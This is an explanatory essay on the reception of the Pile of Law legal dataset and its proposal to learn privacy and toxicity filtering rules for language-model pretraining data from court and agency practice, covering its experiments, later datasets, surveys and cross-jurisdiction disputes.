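# The Reception of Pile of Law's Proposal to Learn Data Filtering from Law

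## What the authors proposed and what their experiments showed

Pile of Law is a collection of about 256GB of English-language legal and administrative text. Seven Stanford University researchers released it in July 2022 with a paper of the same name, which appeared later that year in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Peter Henderson and Mark Krass were equal first authors, followed by Lucia Zheng, Neel Guha, Christopher Manning, Dan Jurafsky and Daniel Ho. *Pile of Law* proposed that people who build language models base their rules for removing private and offensive text on those of courts and governments, which have long had to decide what belongs on the public record. Krass told Stanford Law School, "We wondered, why not import those standards into the machine learning environment?"

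### Why developers filter pretraining data

A language model first learns from pretraining data, a very large body of text that is usually copied mostly from the web. Training adjusts the model to predict missing or upcoming words, and the model can memorize passages and later reproduce them. A web crawl contains medical histories, home addresses, abuse and obscenity, so the model's output can include them too. One way to prevent this is filtering, or removing or altering text before training.

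Henderson and colleagues called the existing filters ad hoc and objected that they ignored context. A list of banned words filters out a slur whether it appears in a threat or in a judge's finding of discrimination. A program that deletes addresses removes the address of a senator's office as well as that of a house where a witness is hiding. Courts distinguish between such cases and give their reasons.

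Filtering has become more common since. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering as a safeguard for openly released models, describes it as a recognized technique for managing risk and lists several leading developers that mention using it. The methods remain fairly blunt. *Apertus* (2025), which documents an open multilingual model, describes anonymizing personal information and then applying a toxicity filter, a program that rates text for offensive content, to drop the 5% of documents with the highest predicted toxicity in each of nine languages. This cutoff removes the same share of documents however much offensive material a language's web pages contain.

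### What is in the dataset

The 2022 release drew on 35 sources, including court opinions, briefs, statutes, regulations, contracts, legislative records and casebooks. Most are from the United States, but others include Canadian decisions, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, debates of the European Parliament and the world's constitutions. The authors kept adding to the collection, and by January 2023 it came to about 291 gibibytes uncompressed, according to their *Dataset Card for Pile of Law* on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. Judging by the file sizes there, opinions and docket filings from CourtListener, a free archive of U.S. court records, make up a little over half of it.

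Only some of the text in Pile of Law bears on filtering. The authors chose sources for three purposes: legal knowledge, forming arguments, and privacy standards. They chose court opinions for privacy standards, and statutes and transcripts mainly for the other two purposes. They also state that the personal information in the data was "previously filtered by the relevant government and federal agencies". This is a fair description of published immigration decisions, but it fits less well with the collection's terms-of-service contracts and posts from Reddit's legal advice forums, which no court has screened.

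### Bright-line rules, a legal floor and learned filters

Henderson and colleagues used the term "potentially sensitive information" for information that could violate a person's privacy interests. Not all identifying information is sensitive in this sense. A judge's name on an opinion, for example, harms nobody. An account of a rape in a small town, however, may expose the victim even if it names no one.

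Pile of Law's proposal has three parts, which require very different amounts of work from a developer. The easiest is to adopt the bright-line rules that courts already apply. For example, Rule 5.2 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone filing in a U.S. federal court to cut Social Security and financial account numbers to the last four digits, birth dates to the year, and the names of minors to initials. Software can find most of these numbers by their pattern. Minors' names are harder to find because a program must first work out who is a minor.

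Pile of Law also proposes that researchers treat U.S. court rules as a minimum standard for filtering, which they may exceed. The argument depends on American courts' strong presumption that their records are public; courts in other countries withhold more. If an American court withholds a detail despite that presumption, a company collecting text from the web will seldom have a better reason to keep it.

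The authors also treated the courts' practice as a minimum for filtering offensive language. Lawyers in English-speaking systems who wrote openly racist briefs would break clear professional rules, so epithets in modern legal text mostly appear in quotations. A developer following the courts would therefore remove deliberate uses of derogatory terms and keep references to them. Henderson and colleagues conceded that the filters of 2022 were not precise enough to do this. They also gave a technical reason for filtering more than the courts do. RoBERTa, then a widely used model, could process at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. If a quoted tirade fills most of that window, the judge's condemnation falls outside it, and the quotation has the same effect in training as the original abuse. This reason is weaker for models with longer windows.

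Professional manners do not remove every kind of bias, and the authors said they could not measure implicit stereotyping in the data. The Hugging Face page for their own model trained on the dataset, *Pile of Law BERT large model (uncased)*, gives an example. When filling a gap in a clerk's description of a robber, the model assigned "black" about one and a half times the probability of "white".

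The most ambitious part of the proposal is to learn contextual rules from the data. When a court replaces an applicant's name with initials, it leaves a record of its decision that privacy outweighed openness in that case. With enough of these records, a researcher can train a model to predict what a court or agency would withhold, instead of writing the rules by hand. But this learned filter also picks up anything else that correlated with the courts' choices, which is the main difficulty in interpreting the experiments.

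### Three studies of privacy

Henderson and colleagues presented their experiments as demonstrations of a path forward and said they were not comprehensive. Two of the three privacy studies concern pseudonymity, the practice of replacing a person's name in a record with initials or a stand-in such as Jane Doe.

One experiment used published decisions of the Board of Immigration Appeals, the U.S. body that reviews immigration judges' rulings. Some decisions give the applicant's full name and others only initials. The authors split the decisions into paragraphs and masked every term that referred to the applicant. They then trained a small language model, DistilBERT, to predict from the remaining words whether the case had used a pseudonym. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for eoir_privacy*, which describes the resulting data, a text-matching program took the labels from the decisions,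 so the immigration judges were in effect the annotators.

The model reached an F1 score of about 80% on paragraphs held back from training. F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of paragraphs marked for a pseudonym that really came from pseudonymous cases. Recall is the share of paragraphs from pseudonymous cases that the model marked. The score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

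F1 is a better measure here than accuracy, the percentage of correct answers. The Hugging Face page for *bert_uncased_L-4_H-512_A-8-finetuned-eoir_privacy*, an even smaller model that an outside user trained on the same data, lists 91.75% accuracy and an F1 of 80.9%. If that F1 refers to the pseudonymous class, as is usual, the two numbers imply that only about 17 to 26% of the paragraphs came from pseudonymous cases. A program that always kept the name would then be right roughly three quarters of the time or more, but it would protect no one and its F1 would be zero.

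To find out what the model relied on, the authors tested it on short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. They removed names and pronouns and began each biography with an added sentence saying that the person was seeking asylum or was a refugee, had experienced torture, had committed a non-violent crime, or had committed a violent one. Sentences about asylum and torture raised the predicted likelihood of pseudonymity, and sentences about crime lowered it. These results are consistent with federal regulations, which restrict disclosure of asylum and torture claims and permit some disclosure where a criminal proceeding is involved, though no regulation deals with criminal history itself.

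The authors also extracted the 100 terms that most strongly indicated pseudonymity, using a statistical method that controlled for the year of the decision because the Board's practice had shifted over time. They dropped terms found in only one case and sorted the rest by hand. Most of the terms concerned asylum, mental competency, immigration status or signs of a criminal proceeding. The last group seems to conflict with the biography test, in which a criminal offense made pseudonymity less likely. This may be because a criminal proceeding is different from a criminal past. The list also included general legal vocabulary, which the authors took as a sign of remaining confounding.

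The immigration study shows that the wording of a paragraph carries information about the Board's choice, and that a model can use some of it to shift its predictions in a direction that matches the regulations. It is less clear whether the model learned the reasons for the choice. Each paragraph takes the label of its whole case, so even a paragraph about filing deadlines is labeled pseudonymous if the case was. The dataset card gives a 75/25 split between training and validation data but no rule for keeping the paragraphs of one decision together, so a model could score well partly by recognizing a case it had already seen. The biographies came without correct answers, so they show which way the predictions move but not how often the model would be right about ordinary web text. The immigration decisions also make up only about 25 mebibytes of the collection, less than a ten-thousandth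 of the 2023 version. The authors advised users to look beyond this data because it reflects the biases of U.S. immigration courts.

The Jane Doe test covered a broader setting and involved no training on pseudonym labels. In ordinary U.S. litigation, a party may ask to proceed under a pseudonym, and the judge weighs factors such as whether the subject matter is highly personal or a minor is involved. The authors collected about 500 paragraphs from court opinions that contained "Jane Doe" or "Jane Roe". For each sentence, they wrote 100 alternatives, each with a random name drawn according to 1990 census frequencies. They scored every version with standard BERT and with a model of the same architecture trained on Pile of Law (on a sample of about 30GB, according to an appendix). To compute a score, they hid each token in turn and added up the log probabilities that the model assigned to the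 hidden tokens. A higher total means that the sentence is more probable according to the model.

On the true pseudonym paragraphs, the model trained on Pile of Law scored "Jane Doe" about 3 points higher, relative to ordinary names, than standard BERT did. If the logarithms are natural, that is a factor of about twenty. A model trained on court records has seen "Jane Doe" many times and might favor it everywhere, so the authors ran the same comparison on the biographies, where no pseudonym is called for. They found a slight general bias toward "Jane Doe", but the gain on the court paragraphs remained after they allowed for it.

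However, the control biographies call for no pseudonym and are also not court text, so a model that had merely learned to predict "Jane Doe" in anything that sounds like an American judicial opinion would produce the same pattern. Separating the two explanations would require court paragraphs in which the parties appeared under their own names, ideally in lawsuits about similar subjects. The test supports the modest claim that training on legal text changes how a model handles pseudonyms, but it is weaker evidence that the model has learned when a pseudonym is appropriate.

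In the remaining privacy study, the authors did not train a model. They compared the Board of Veterans' Appeals with the Department of Labor's Employees' Compensation Appeals Board, both of which decide how disabled a claimant is. They ran a tool for removing health information on all of both agencies' decisions. The tool follows HIPAA, the U.S. health privacy law, which does not bind either agency when it decides claims.

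| What the tool flagged | Veterans' appeals | Labor appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a medical facility | 96% of decisions | 100% of decisions |
| Name of a physician | 0.36% of decisions | about 26% of decisions |

Dates appeared in 99% of decisions. A developer who applied the tool to this text would therefore alter nearly every document, even though the agencies had judged the same details fit to publish. This is good evidence that a filter built for hospital records works poorly on legal ones.

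The gap in physicians' names is harder to interpret. Henderson and colleagues argued that fraud by physicians is more common in workers' compensation, so the public has a stronger interest in knowing who signed the medical reports, whereas the veterans' board relies on testimony from the government's own doctors. That may well be right, but the counts alone cannot confirm it. A seventyfold difference could also come from house style, or from the tool recognizing names better in one agency's format than in the other's, and a learned filter would copy it whatever the cause.

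### Toxicity filters on Supreme Court opinions

For offensive language, the authors tested how well four existing filters (profanity-check, Detoxify, ToxiGen and Google's Perspective) worked on U.S. Supreme Court decisions, instead of training a filter on legal text. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data, according to the head of engineering at the Google unit behind it, quoted in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). The service will shut down at the end of December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to rerun this part of the study as the authors did it.

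The authors measured agreement between profanity-check and Perspective with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. κ was very low for individual sentences, though it was higher for more recent decisions. Old-fashioned language accounts for part of the low agreement. But the share of sentences rated as probably toxic also jumped in civil rights cases between 1950 and 1970, when the Court was dismantling legal segregation. Judges in those years probably quoted racist laws in order to strike them down.

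Single sentences from three decisions illustrate this. *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) struck down a ban on interracial marriage, and the sentence from it describes the ban's criminal penalty. The sentence from *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) declares that Black descendants of enslaved people are not citizens. *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969) struck down a city's obstacle to fair housing laws, and its sentence reads, "The majority needs no protection against discrimination."

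| Decision | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Loving* | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Dred Scott* | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| *Hunter* | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

All four filters scored the sentence from *Loving* above the one from *Dred Scott*. A developer using any of them could therefore pick a cutoff that deletes the text that ended a racist law and keeps the text that denied Black Americans citizenship, but no cutoff would do the reverse. The authors warned that filtering could easily remove both *Loving* and *Hunter* while leaving *Dred Scott* in. On these scores, only ToxiGen would produce exactly that result, with a cutoff between 0.54 and 0.81, because the other three gave *Hunter* very low scores. The scores show that the error can happen but not how often, since they cover only three hand-picked sentences, scored without the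 opinions around them.

The length of the text also affected its toxicity score. The authors took the 5,000 sentences that ToxiGen had rated most toxic and added the two sentences before and after each one. The score fell by 55 to 57 percentage points. Some of that fall may be correct, because context can reveal that a slur was only quoted, but the authors found examples where the passage was plainly still toxic. The size of the fall should be read with some caution, because sentences chosen for their extreme scores have little room to move except downward. Even so, a developer who scores whole pages may miss an offensive sentence that scoring line by line would catch.

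The toxicity study provides stronger evidence against existing filters than for a replacement. Henderson and colleagues showed that off-the-shelf tools conflict with one another and with the way courts treat quoted language. They suggested that researchers could use Pile of Law to develop better tools, but did not build one themselves. They did train a privacy filter, but said that such filters need more work before anyone uses them on text very different from court records, which describes most pretraining data. They also did not filter a web crawl by these rules and train a language model on the result, so they did not measure how much less private or offensive text such a model would produce, or how much ability it would lose.

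## How later datasets and surveys used the work

Pile of Law offered later researchers a collection of legal text, a proposal to derive filtering rules from that text, and a warning that common toxicity filters misjudge court opinions. Later work has most clearly reused the text. Surveys mention the filtering proposal but tend to treat it as a feature of the dataset, and a large 2025 collection that includes U.S. case law still relies on much the same kinds of filters.

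### Stanford's account for general readers

Stanford HAI published an early summary, *Borrowing from the Law to Filter Training Data for Foundation Models*, on August 10, 2022, about six weeks after the paper. It credits the model trained on immigration decisions with "80% accuracy", but *Pile of Law* reports an F1 score of about 80%. The summary's wording understates the result, because most of the paragraphs came from cases that gave the applicant's name, and a program that never recommended a pseudonym could be right about as often.

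The article's example of an overzealous toxicity filter is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation, and it warns that current filters could remove important portions of the opinion. The paper's main text discusses *Loving*, *Hunter* and *Dred Scott*, and *Brown* appears only in the appendices. Henderson and colleagues give only one measurement for *Brown*, which is that the sentence at the 97.5th percentile of toxicity scored 0.535 on Perspective. About one sentence in forty scored at least that high, so a developer who deleted every sentence above 0.5 would lose some of the opinion. The appendix does not show which sentences these are or whether they are important. The article also omits *Dred Scott*, so it leaves out the more troubling finding that a filter can keep a racist ruling while deleting the text that ended a racist law.

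Henderson's advice in the article was to "think more carefully before you take a filter off the shelf". The team hoped to extend its privacy filters beyond legal documents, perhaps to pseudonymize asylum seekers' names in a dataset as broad as the internet. It also wanted to build models that could do legal reasoning, which might one day check lawyers' citations and make legal help cheaper. Later datasets contributed much more to legal models than to privacy on the wider web.

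### Reuse of the legal text

Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues (2023) included the whole January 2023 version of Pile of Law in *MultiLegalPile* and state that they left it unaltered. It accounts for 292GB, or 42%, of the corpus's 689GB of legal text, which covers 24 languages and 17 jurisdictions. Because of this one source, English makes up more than half the words in the corpus, which was meant to reduce the dominance of English. Daniel Ho is an author of both papers, so the lack of added filtering in the Pile of Law portion was not due to unfamiliarity with the proposal.

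The team did filter another part of the corpus, but by topic. From mC4, a 27-terabyte multilingual web crawl, it kept pages containing references such as "Art. 5" or "§ 8". The team then checked 20 pages per language by hand and tightened the search patterns. In the English samples, the share of pages that were legal text rose from 20% to 85%, and the whole selection shrank from 133GB to 106GB. This is a sensible way to find legal text, but a page that cites a statute can also name the victim of a crime. Courts have not screened these pages, so they are the kind of material for which Henderson and colleagues wanted better privacy rules.

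The version that Niklaus and colleagues copied had grown mostly in legal coverage. According to the dataset card on Hugging Face, the largest source added in January 2023 was office actions, the letters in which U.S. patent examiners respond to applications. They take up about 45 gibibytes, more than a seventh of the total, while the immigration decisions that supplied the privacy filter's labels are still a tiny fraction of it.

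How much the text improves legal models is less clear. Henderson and colleagues tested their own model on CaseHOLD, a set of more than 53,000 questions about which of five statements is the holding of a cited case. The model's F1 was 75.0, compared with 71.3 for a standard BERT of the same size and 78.5 for a smaller model trained only on case law. In their survey of legal language models, *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models for artificial intelligence*, Greco and Tagarelli (2023) point out that the Pile of Law model did not beat the case-law one. They suggest that the variety of the data limited its benefit.

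*Pile of Law* also offers that explanation, among others. It reports that training was unstable and required a very low learning rate, that one full pass over the data could not be completed, and that the model might be undertrained. The English models in *MultiLegalPile*, whose training text came largely from Pile of Law, later set the best results on five of the seven tasks in LexGLUE, a benchmark that includes CaseHOLD. They started from a model already trained on 2.5 terabytes of web text, so their scores do not isolate Pile of Law's contribution, but they do suggest that variety was not the main obstacle. The benchmarks test how well a model reads law, not whether it can tell what to withhold, so none of these scores is evidence about filtering.

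The Pile of Law compilation carries a Creative Commons license (CC BY-NC-SA 4.0) that lets people copy and adapt it for non-commercial purposes if they give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms. Individual sources have their own conditions. Most of the U.S. government documents are in the public domain, while the European Court of Human Rights requires written permission for commercial use. Court filings can also contain copyrighted exhibits. In a lawsuit between the owner of Dr. Seuss's works and a comics publisher, the exhibits included entire books, so Henderson and colleagues advised leaving docket filings out of the training data for models that might generate competing works.

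The card on Hugging Face also includes a request not to re-host the data where search engines can index it. This extends a privacy practice of legal archives such as CourtListener to everyone who copies the data, and it requires no filtering. The opinions remain public, but a search for a litigant's name should not turn up a copy. The license terms do not restrict the filtering proposal, so a company that may not train on the dataset can still use the paper's approach to remove Social Security numbers from a web crawl.

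On August 25, 2026, the Hugging Face page for *Pile of Law* listed 19 models, 5 datasets and 65 Spaces (applications hosted on the site) as citing the paper. These counts show continuing interest in the paper but not what each project used from it, since a legal chatbot counts the same as a privacy filter. They may also include the authors' own releases. At least one outsider retrained the immigration privacy filter, using a smaller model.

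### How the surveys describe the filtering proposal

Greco and Tagarelli describe Pile of Law as a corpus designed to address ethical issues in pretraining, and they mention both pseudonym experiments. They also write that filtering rules applied to the data keep a model from learning toxic or private content. This is a misunderstanding. Henderson and colleagues checked for Social Security numbers with a Microsoft tool and dropped Reddit posts that contained profanity, but otherwise left the text largely as they found it. (For the Reddit posts they used profanity-check, one of the four filters whose handling of Supreme Court opinions they criticized.)

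Henderson and colleagues kept the remaining names in the dataset because automatic removal would leave readers unable to tell that a sentence refers to *Brown* and Justice Warren, and because a court's publication terms may require accurate copies. They also retained offensive passages so that researchers could use them to develop filters that consider context. A developer who assumed that the dataset was already clean would therefore train a model on epithets quoted in discrimination cases and on the names of criminal defendants. Greco and Tagarelli credit the paper with showing that models can learn toxicity rules as well as privacy rules from the data, although Henderson and colleagues trained only a privacy filter.

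The one-sentence summary above the abstract on Hugging Face contains a similar confusion when it states that pretraining on the dataset "can improve ethical filtering of toxic or private content". The Jane Doe test suggests only that training on Pile of Law changes how a model handles pseudonyms. Such training does not remove anything from a developer's other data.

*Natural Language Processing for the Legal Domain*, a 2024 survey, correctly states that courts and agencies did the filtering in the source documents. It credits *Pile of Law* with "actionable insights" for filtering data before pretraining, a phrase that also appears in that paper's introduction, but does not test whether the insights work. It also limits their purpose to the ethical use of language processing in legal applications, whereas Henderson and colleagues addressed people training language models in any field.

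The survey's discussion of privacy does not mention the proposal. It lists remedies such as anonymization, federated learning and differential privacy, which adds statistical noise during training so that no single document has much influence on the model. These methods can limit what a model reveals about a given record, but they do not determine which information deserves protection. Henderson and colleagues looked to the courts to answer that question, and a developer could combine their approach with any of these methods.

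The surveys may have made Pile of Law's filtering proposal harder to notice by classifying the paper as a source of pretraining data. Greco and Tagarelli list it among datasets, with "pre-training" as its task, and *Natural Language Processing for the Legal Domain* puts it under large corpora for pretraining. Someone looking for a way to clean a web crawl would also have little reason to read a survey of legal language processing.

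### Copyright law as a test for training data

Some dataset builders use copyright law to decide what a model may learn from. *SILO Language Models* (2023) presents a model trained only on the Open License Corpus, which contains public-domain and permissively licensed text. Legally riskier text is kept out of training and stored in a separate datastore, from which it can be retrieved when the model produces output. If the owner of a text objects, the operator can delete it from the datastore.

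This design could also help with privacy. *Pile of Law* suggests removal requests as a stopgap for people whose information is in the training data. Deleting a document from a dataset does not erase what a finished model has memorized, but deleting it from a datastore takes effect at once. Removal requests still require the person affected to notice the problem first.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger collection built on similar principles, with 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. The paper compares it with KL3M, a 3-terabyte dataset with a stricter copyright standard. KL3M excludes even text whose license requires adapted versions to be shared on the same terms, so it consists almost entirely of government documents. KL3M resembles Pile of Law in content, but the reason for choosing the documents is different.

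Copyright and privacy rules also apply to different amounts of text. A U.S. court opinion is entirely in the public domain, so a license check admits all of it, including an account of an assault that could identify the victim. A privacy rule may protect one name or detail in the same document.

Training general models only on documents that governments have already screened is not practical either. Kandpal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models of identical design on several datasets. The model trained on KL3M scored below the one trained on the filtered Common Pile on every benchmark, and a model trained on FineWeb, a dataset of ordinary web text, did best on most of them. The datasets differ in many ways besides their share of government text, but such results give developers a reason to keep using web text, for which they have to make the privacy decisions themselves.

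### Privacy and toxicity filters on case law

The Common Pile includes much of the same kind of legal text as Pile of Law. Kandpal and colleagues excluded anything under a non-commercial license, which ruled out Pile of Law as a whole, so they took public-domain decisions from CourtListener and from the Caselaw Access Project, which contains 40 million pages of U.S. court decisions. They released the Common Pile in fairly raw form and cleaned it before training.

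To remove personal information from text other than code, their cleaning process uses search patterns that replace email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders. Rule 5.2, the federal court rule on Social Security numbers, account numbers, birth dates and minors' names, covers none of these. The patterns would remove the phone number of a lawyer's office, although *Pile of Law* gives a lawyer's office contact details as an example of information that identifies someone without being sensitive. They would also leave in place a Social Security number that a court had overlooked. Recent opinions should rarely contain one, but Rule 5.2 took effect only in 2007 and the Caselaw Access Project's decisions span 365 years. Patterns for the missing numbers and dates would be easy to add.

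To detect offensive language, Kandpal and colleagues used two classifiers trained on the Jigsaw Toxic Comment dataset, which contains human-labeled online comments. The classifiers use fastText, a fast method that relies mainly on the words and short phrases in a text. Henderson and colleagues had warned against using tools made for other kinds of text to score court opinions, which may quote abuse in order to condemn it. Detoxify, also trained on the Jigsaw comments, gave the sentence from *Loving* more than twice the toxicity score of the one from *Dred Scott*.

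The Common Pile classifiers may behave differently, depending largely on the cutoff and on whether they score single sentences or whole documents. In the earlier experiment, a few sentences of context lowered ToxiGen's scores sharply, so scoring whole documents might spare most civil rights opinions but would also let more abusive text through. The benchmarks that Kandpal and colleagues ran would hardly reveal either error, because they mostly test general knowledge and common sense. Comparing the collection before and after filtering would be more informative. Kandpal and colleagues released both versions and their code, so a researcher could list the removed opinions and check whether discrimination cases make up an unusual share of them.

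*Apertus* combines the same two steps, removing personal information and applying a toxicity classifier. Filtering for safety targets different material. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, concerns knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the lessons in *Pile of Law* about privacy and offensive speech give little direct guidance on that. In principle, a developer could also study how governments restrict dangerous information, but a classified document usually leaves no public text for a model to learn from. When a case uses a pseudonym, the rest of the case stays on the public record, so a model can learn what kind of case called for one.

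## Arguments over using law, and whose law, as the standard

Henderson and colleagues turned to courts partly for their experience and partly because of how legal rules are made. A company that writes its own list of banned words is not accountable to outsiders for it. In 2002 Congress passed a law directing the Supreme Court to protect privacy in electronic filings, which led to Rule 5.2. A committee drafted the rule, the public commented on it, and Congress could have blocked it before it took effect. Anyone who dislikes the rule can campaign to amend it. A filter that follows it therefore has some public authority, even if a company could write a better filter.

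The authors limited this argument to procedure, writing that they "do not take the position that legal rules are optimal nor monolithic".

The argument suits Pile of Law's bright-line rules better than its learned filters. The Board of Immigration Appeals, whose members the Attorney General appoints, decided case by case which immigration applicants should appear under initials, without public consultation. A model trained on those decisions then generalizes in ways that no court or legislature has approved. The filter may still work well, but it has much less public authority than Rule 5.2.

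### A response from AI safety

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, responded on July 13, 2022 with a blog post, *Pile of Law and Law-Following AI*. He had been writing a series on law-following AI, his term for AI designed to obey the law. He expected that language models trained further on legal text would behave better by legal standards in some respects, and he took the paper's pseudonymity experiments as evidence of this. He also expected that such models could help other AI systems comply with the law, and he pointed to the paper's suggestion that contextual privacy filters could become part of how developers prepare data. He admitted that he had not thought of learning privacy and toxicity rules from legal text.

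O'Keefe was encouraged by the result but called it "a very weak form of legal rule-learning" and declined to present it as "a major vindication" of his program. The models had picked up statistical trends in legal documents. A law-following system would have to take in far more information about both facts and law, and reason explicitly about the legal consequences of its planned actions. Engineers would also have to build it into AI agents so that it constrained what they did.

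Even this reading is slightly generous. O'Keefe wrote that the immigration model "correctly learns" to favor pseudonyms for refugees and torture victims, but the biographies used in that test had no correct answers. Even a more accurate privacy filter would change only what a model reads, whereas law-following AI concerns what a model does. A developer could remove every detail that a court would withhold and still have a model that helps a user break the law.

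One commenter on the post, who had worked on privacy and transparency in criminal justice, remained unsure about law-following AI but agreed that the paper helped move it from theory toward experiment. Another worried that people who need anonymity for their protection may still be worse off than people who don't, and wanted courts either to do without it or to phase it out for particular groups. A filter trained on past decisions would hinder this change, because it would keep recommending pseudonyms for the groups that needed them when courts decided those cases.

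### One sentence in four court systems

The most obvious objection to a legal standard is that countries disagree. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged this, and Greco and Tagarelli repeat the point in their survey, adding that the paper did not identify all the filters implicit in the data. An invented example shows how large the disagreement can be. The judgment in an ordinary contract dispute contains this line about one of the parties, an adult: "Thomas Berger, born March 4, 1961, has a 1989 conviction for burglary."

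| Court system | What the published version would contain |
|---|---|
| United States | Thomas Berger, born 1961, has a 1989 conviction for burglary. |
| Canada | Thomas Berger, born 1961, has a 1989 conviction for burglary. |
| Germany | B. has a 1989 conviction for burglary (if the court mentions it at all). |
| China | Thomas Berger, born March 4, 1961, has a 1989 conviction for burglary. |

In the United States, Rule 5.2 shortens the birth date but does not protect adults' names or criminal records. Some states let people seal or expunge old convictions, but Berger would have to start that separate procedure himself.

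Canadian courts produce much the same text by a different method. The Canadian Judicial Council, a body of senior judges, has recommended that judges leave out identifiers such as the day and month of a person's birth. Judges normally keep names unless a statute or a publication ban protects them, as is common for victims of sexual offenses.

German courts replace the names of private parties with initials or other letters and remove birth dates before they publish a decision. German law also erases most convictions from the national register after a number of years without a new offense, and from then on they generally can't be held against the person in legal dealings. Unless Berger reoffended, a German judge would probably have no reason to mention the burglary.

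Surprisingly, the 2016 rules of China's Supreme People's Court on publishing judgments online require courts to keep the names and birth dates of parties in most cases. Courts replace names in family and inheritance disputes, as well as the names of minors and of victims and witnesses in criminal trials. They also delete home addresses, identity numbers and health information. None of this would alter Berger's sentence. The previous rules, from 2013, hid the names of many defendants with sentences of three years or less, so the standard had changed considerably by 2016. Chinese courts have since put far fewer judgments online, and their practice may now be stricter than the written rules.

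### The legal floor and the choice of jurisdiction

Henderson and colleagues addressed the problem of whose law to use by treating U.S. rules as a minimum and by allowing researchers to choose the jurisdiction that best matches their values.

The Chinese rules show that American courts are not the most open on every point, but they do not refute the idea of a floor, since a developer anywhere can cut birth dates to the year with little harm to the text. But the floor settles little. The countries in the table disagree most about whether Berger's name should appear next to his conviction, and the U.S. rule permits a developer to remove more but gives no further guidance. Henderson told Stanford Law School that the team did not want models to "associate people with their private content or with harmful characteristics". A name beside a burglary conviction is such an association, and a developer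 who stopped at the floor would leave it in.

Choosing a stricter country's law would settle the matter, but it would give the developer back some of the discretion that the proposal was meant to reduce. How much depends on whether the developer adopts one country's rules or combines rules from several. A company that announces it will follow German publication practice commits itself to rules it did not write, including the inconvenient ones, and outsiders can check whether it follows them. A company that takes its rule on names from Germany, its rule on birth dates from China and its rule on convictions from the United States can justify almost any filter by citing a law for each part. Pile of Law's argument from public deliberation supports only the first approach, and even then the company's preference for Germany rests on its own value judgment.

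Web crawls make the choice even harder. Berger might live in Germany while an American site hosts the page about him and a Swiss laboratory trains the model, so "the matching jurisdiction" could mean any of the three countries. The problem is sharper for offensive speech, since Germany criminalizes Holocaust denial and the U.S. Constitution protects it.

The data also limits the choice. A developer can apply another country's written rules to any text, but a learned filter needs examples of that country's decisions. Measured by file size on Hugging Face, decisions from two Canadian provinces and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights together make up about a tenth of one percent of the 2023 version of Pile of Law, which has no collection of German or Chinese judgments. *MultiLegalPile* covers 17 jurisdictions, but if its records were simply pooled, sentences like Berger's would include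 the name in some countries' judgments and omit it in others'. Unless the filter were also told which country each judgment came from, it would learn a compromise that no court follows.

### A taxonomy drawn from many countries

Another way to deal with conflicting laws is to combine their definitions instead of choosing among them. Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023) did this in *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, independently of Pile of Law, which they do not cite. They collected definitions of personal information from the United States, the European Union, Brazil, China, South Africa and elsewhere, and sorted the information into six classes. These range from characteristics a person has at birth, such as nationality, to strings of characters that can identify someone, such as an email address or bank account number.

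They also defined four levels of risk. The lowest covers information that applies only to a large group. The highest, "extreme", covers information that identifies one individual and reveals something sensitive about that person. The sentence about Berger would be extreme in its original form if an old conviction counts as sensitive. It would very likely remain extreme after an American court had removed the day and month of his birth, so the taxonomy covers the association that the U.S. floor misses.

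However, Subramani and colleagues' taxonomy measures only the danger of disclosure. A court deciding whether to print a name also considers why the public might need it, and may decide differently for a burglar than for a mayor who took bribes. Four researchers set the taxonomy's risk levels, so it also lacks the public authority that Henderson and colleagues valued in law.

Their experiment bears more directly on the proposal. The team searched two large training datasets, C4 and the Pile, for personal information. C4 is a filtered web crawl of about 365 million documents, and the Pile is a general collection separate from Pile of Law. They used search patterns and Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines patterns with trained models. Henderson and colleagues had used Presidio to check their own dataset. For each type of information, the team then checked 200 of each method's detections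 in C4 by hand.

| Type of information | Share of Presidio's detections that were correct |
|---|---|
| Email address | 99% |
| Phone number | 95.5% |
| Name | 52% |
| Credit card number | 2.5% |
| U.S. bank account number | 0.5% |
| U.S. Social Security number | 0% |

The kinds of number that Rule 5.2 covers are at the bottom of the table. Presidio reported about 2.35 million Social Security numbers in C4, but none of those the researchers sampled was real. Many of these false detections were book numbers, article numbers or manufacturers' part numbers. The search patterns did no better. A developer who applied the supposedly easy part of Pile of Law's proposal to a web crawl would damage a great deal of harmless text.

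Even with no correct detections in a sample of 200, up to about 1.5% of all the detections in C4 could be real Social Security numbers, or some 35,000. The researchers came across a page in C4 that listed the numbers of dead people with their names and locations. A random sample can easily miss such lists because they put many numbers in one place. The study also could not measure how many real numbers both methods overlooked. Developers can learn from court rules what to look for, but finding it in web text is a separate technical problem, and common tools were bad at it in 2023.

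### Rules for court records and rules for training

Even if every country had the same rules, they would still be rules for publishing court records. The public deliberation behind Rule 5.2 was about what people should be able to read in a case file, not what a language model should learn.

Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, explains why this could matter. According to the theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the setting it came from. The relevant factors are who shares it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, if a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence, the doctor can tell a specialist without breaking the norms of medicine, but giving the same information to the patient's employer would break them.

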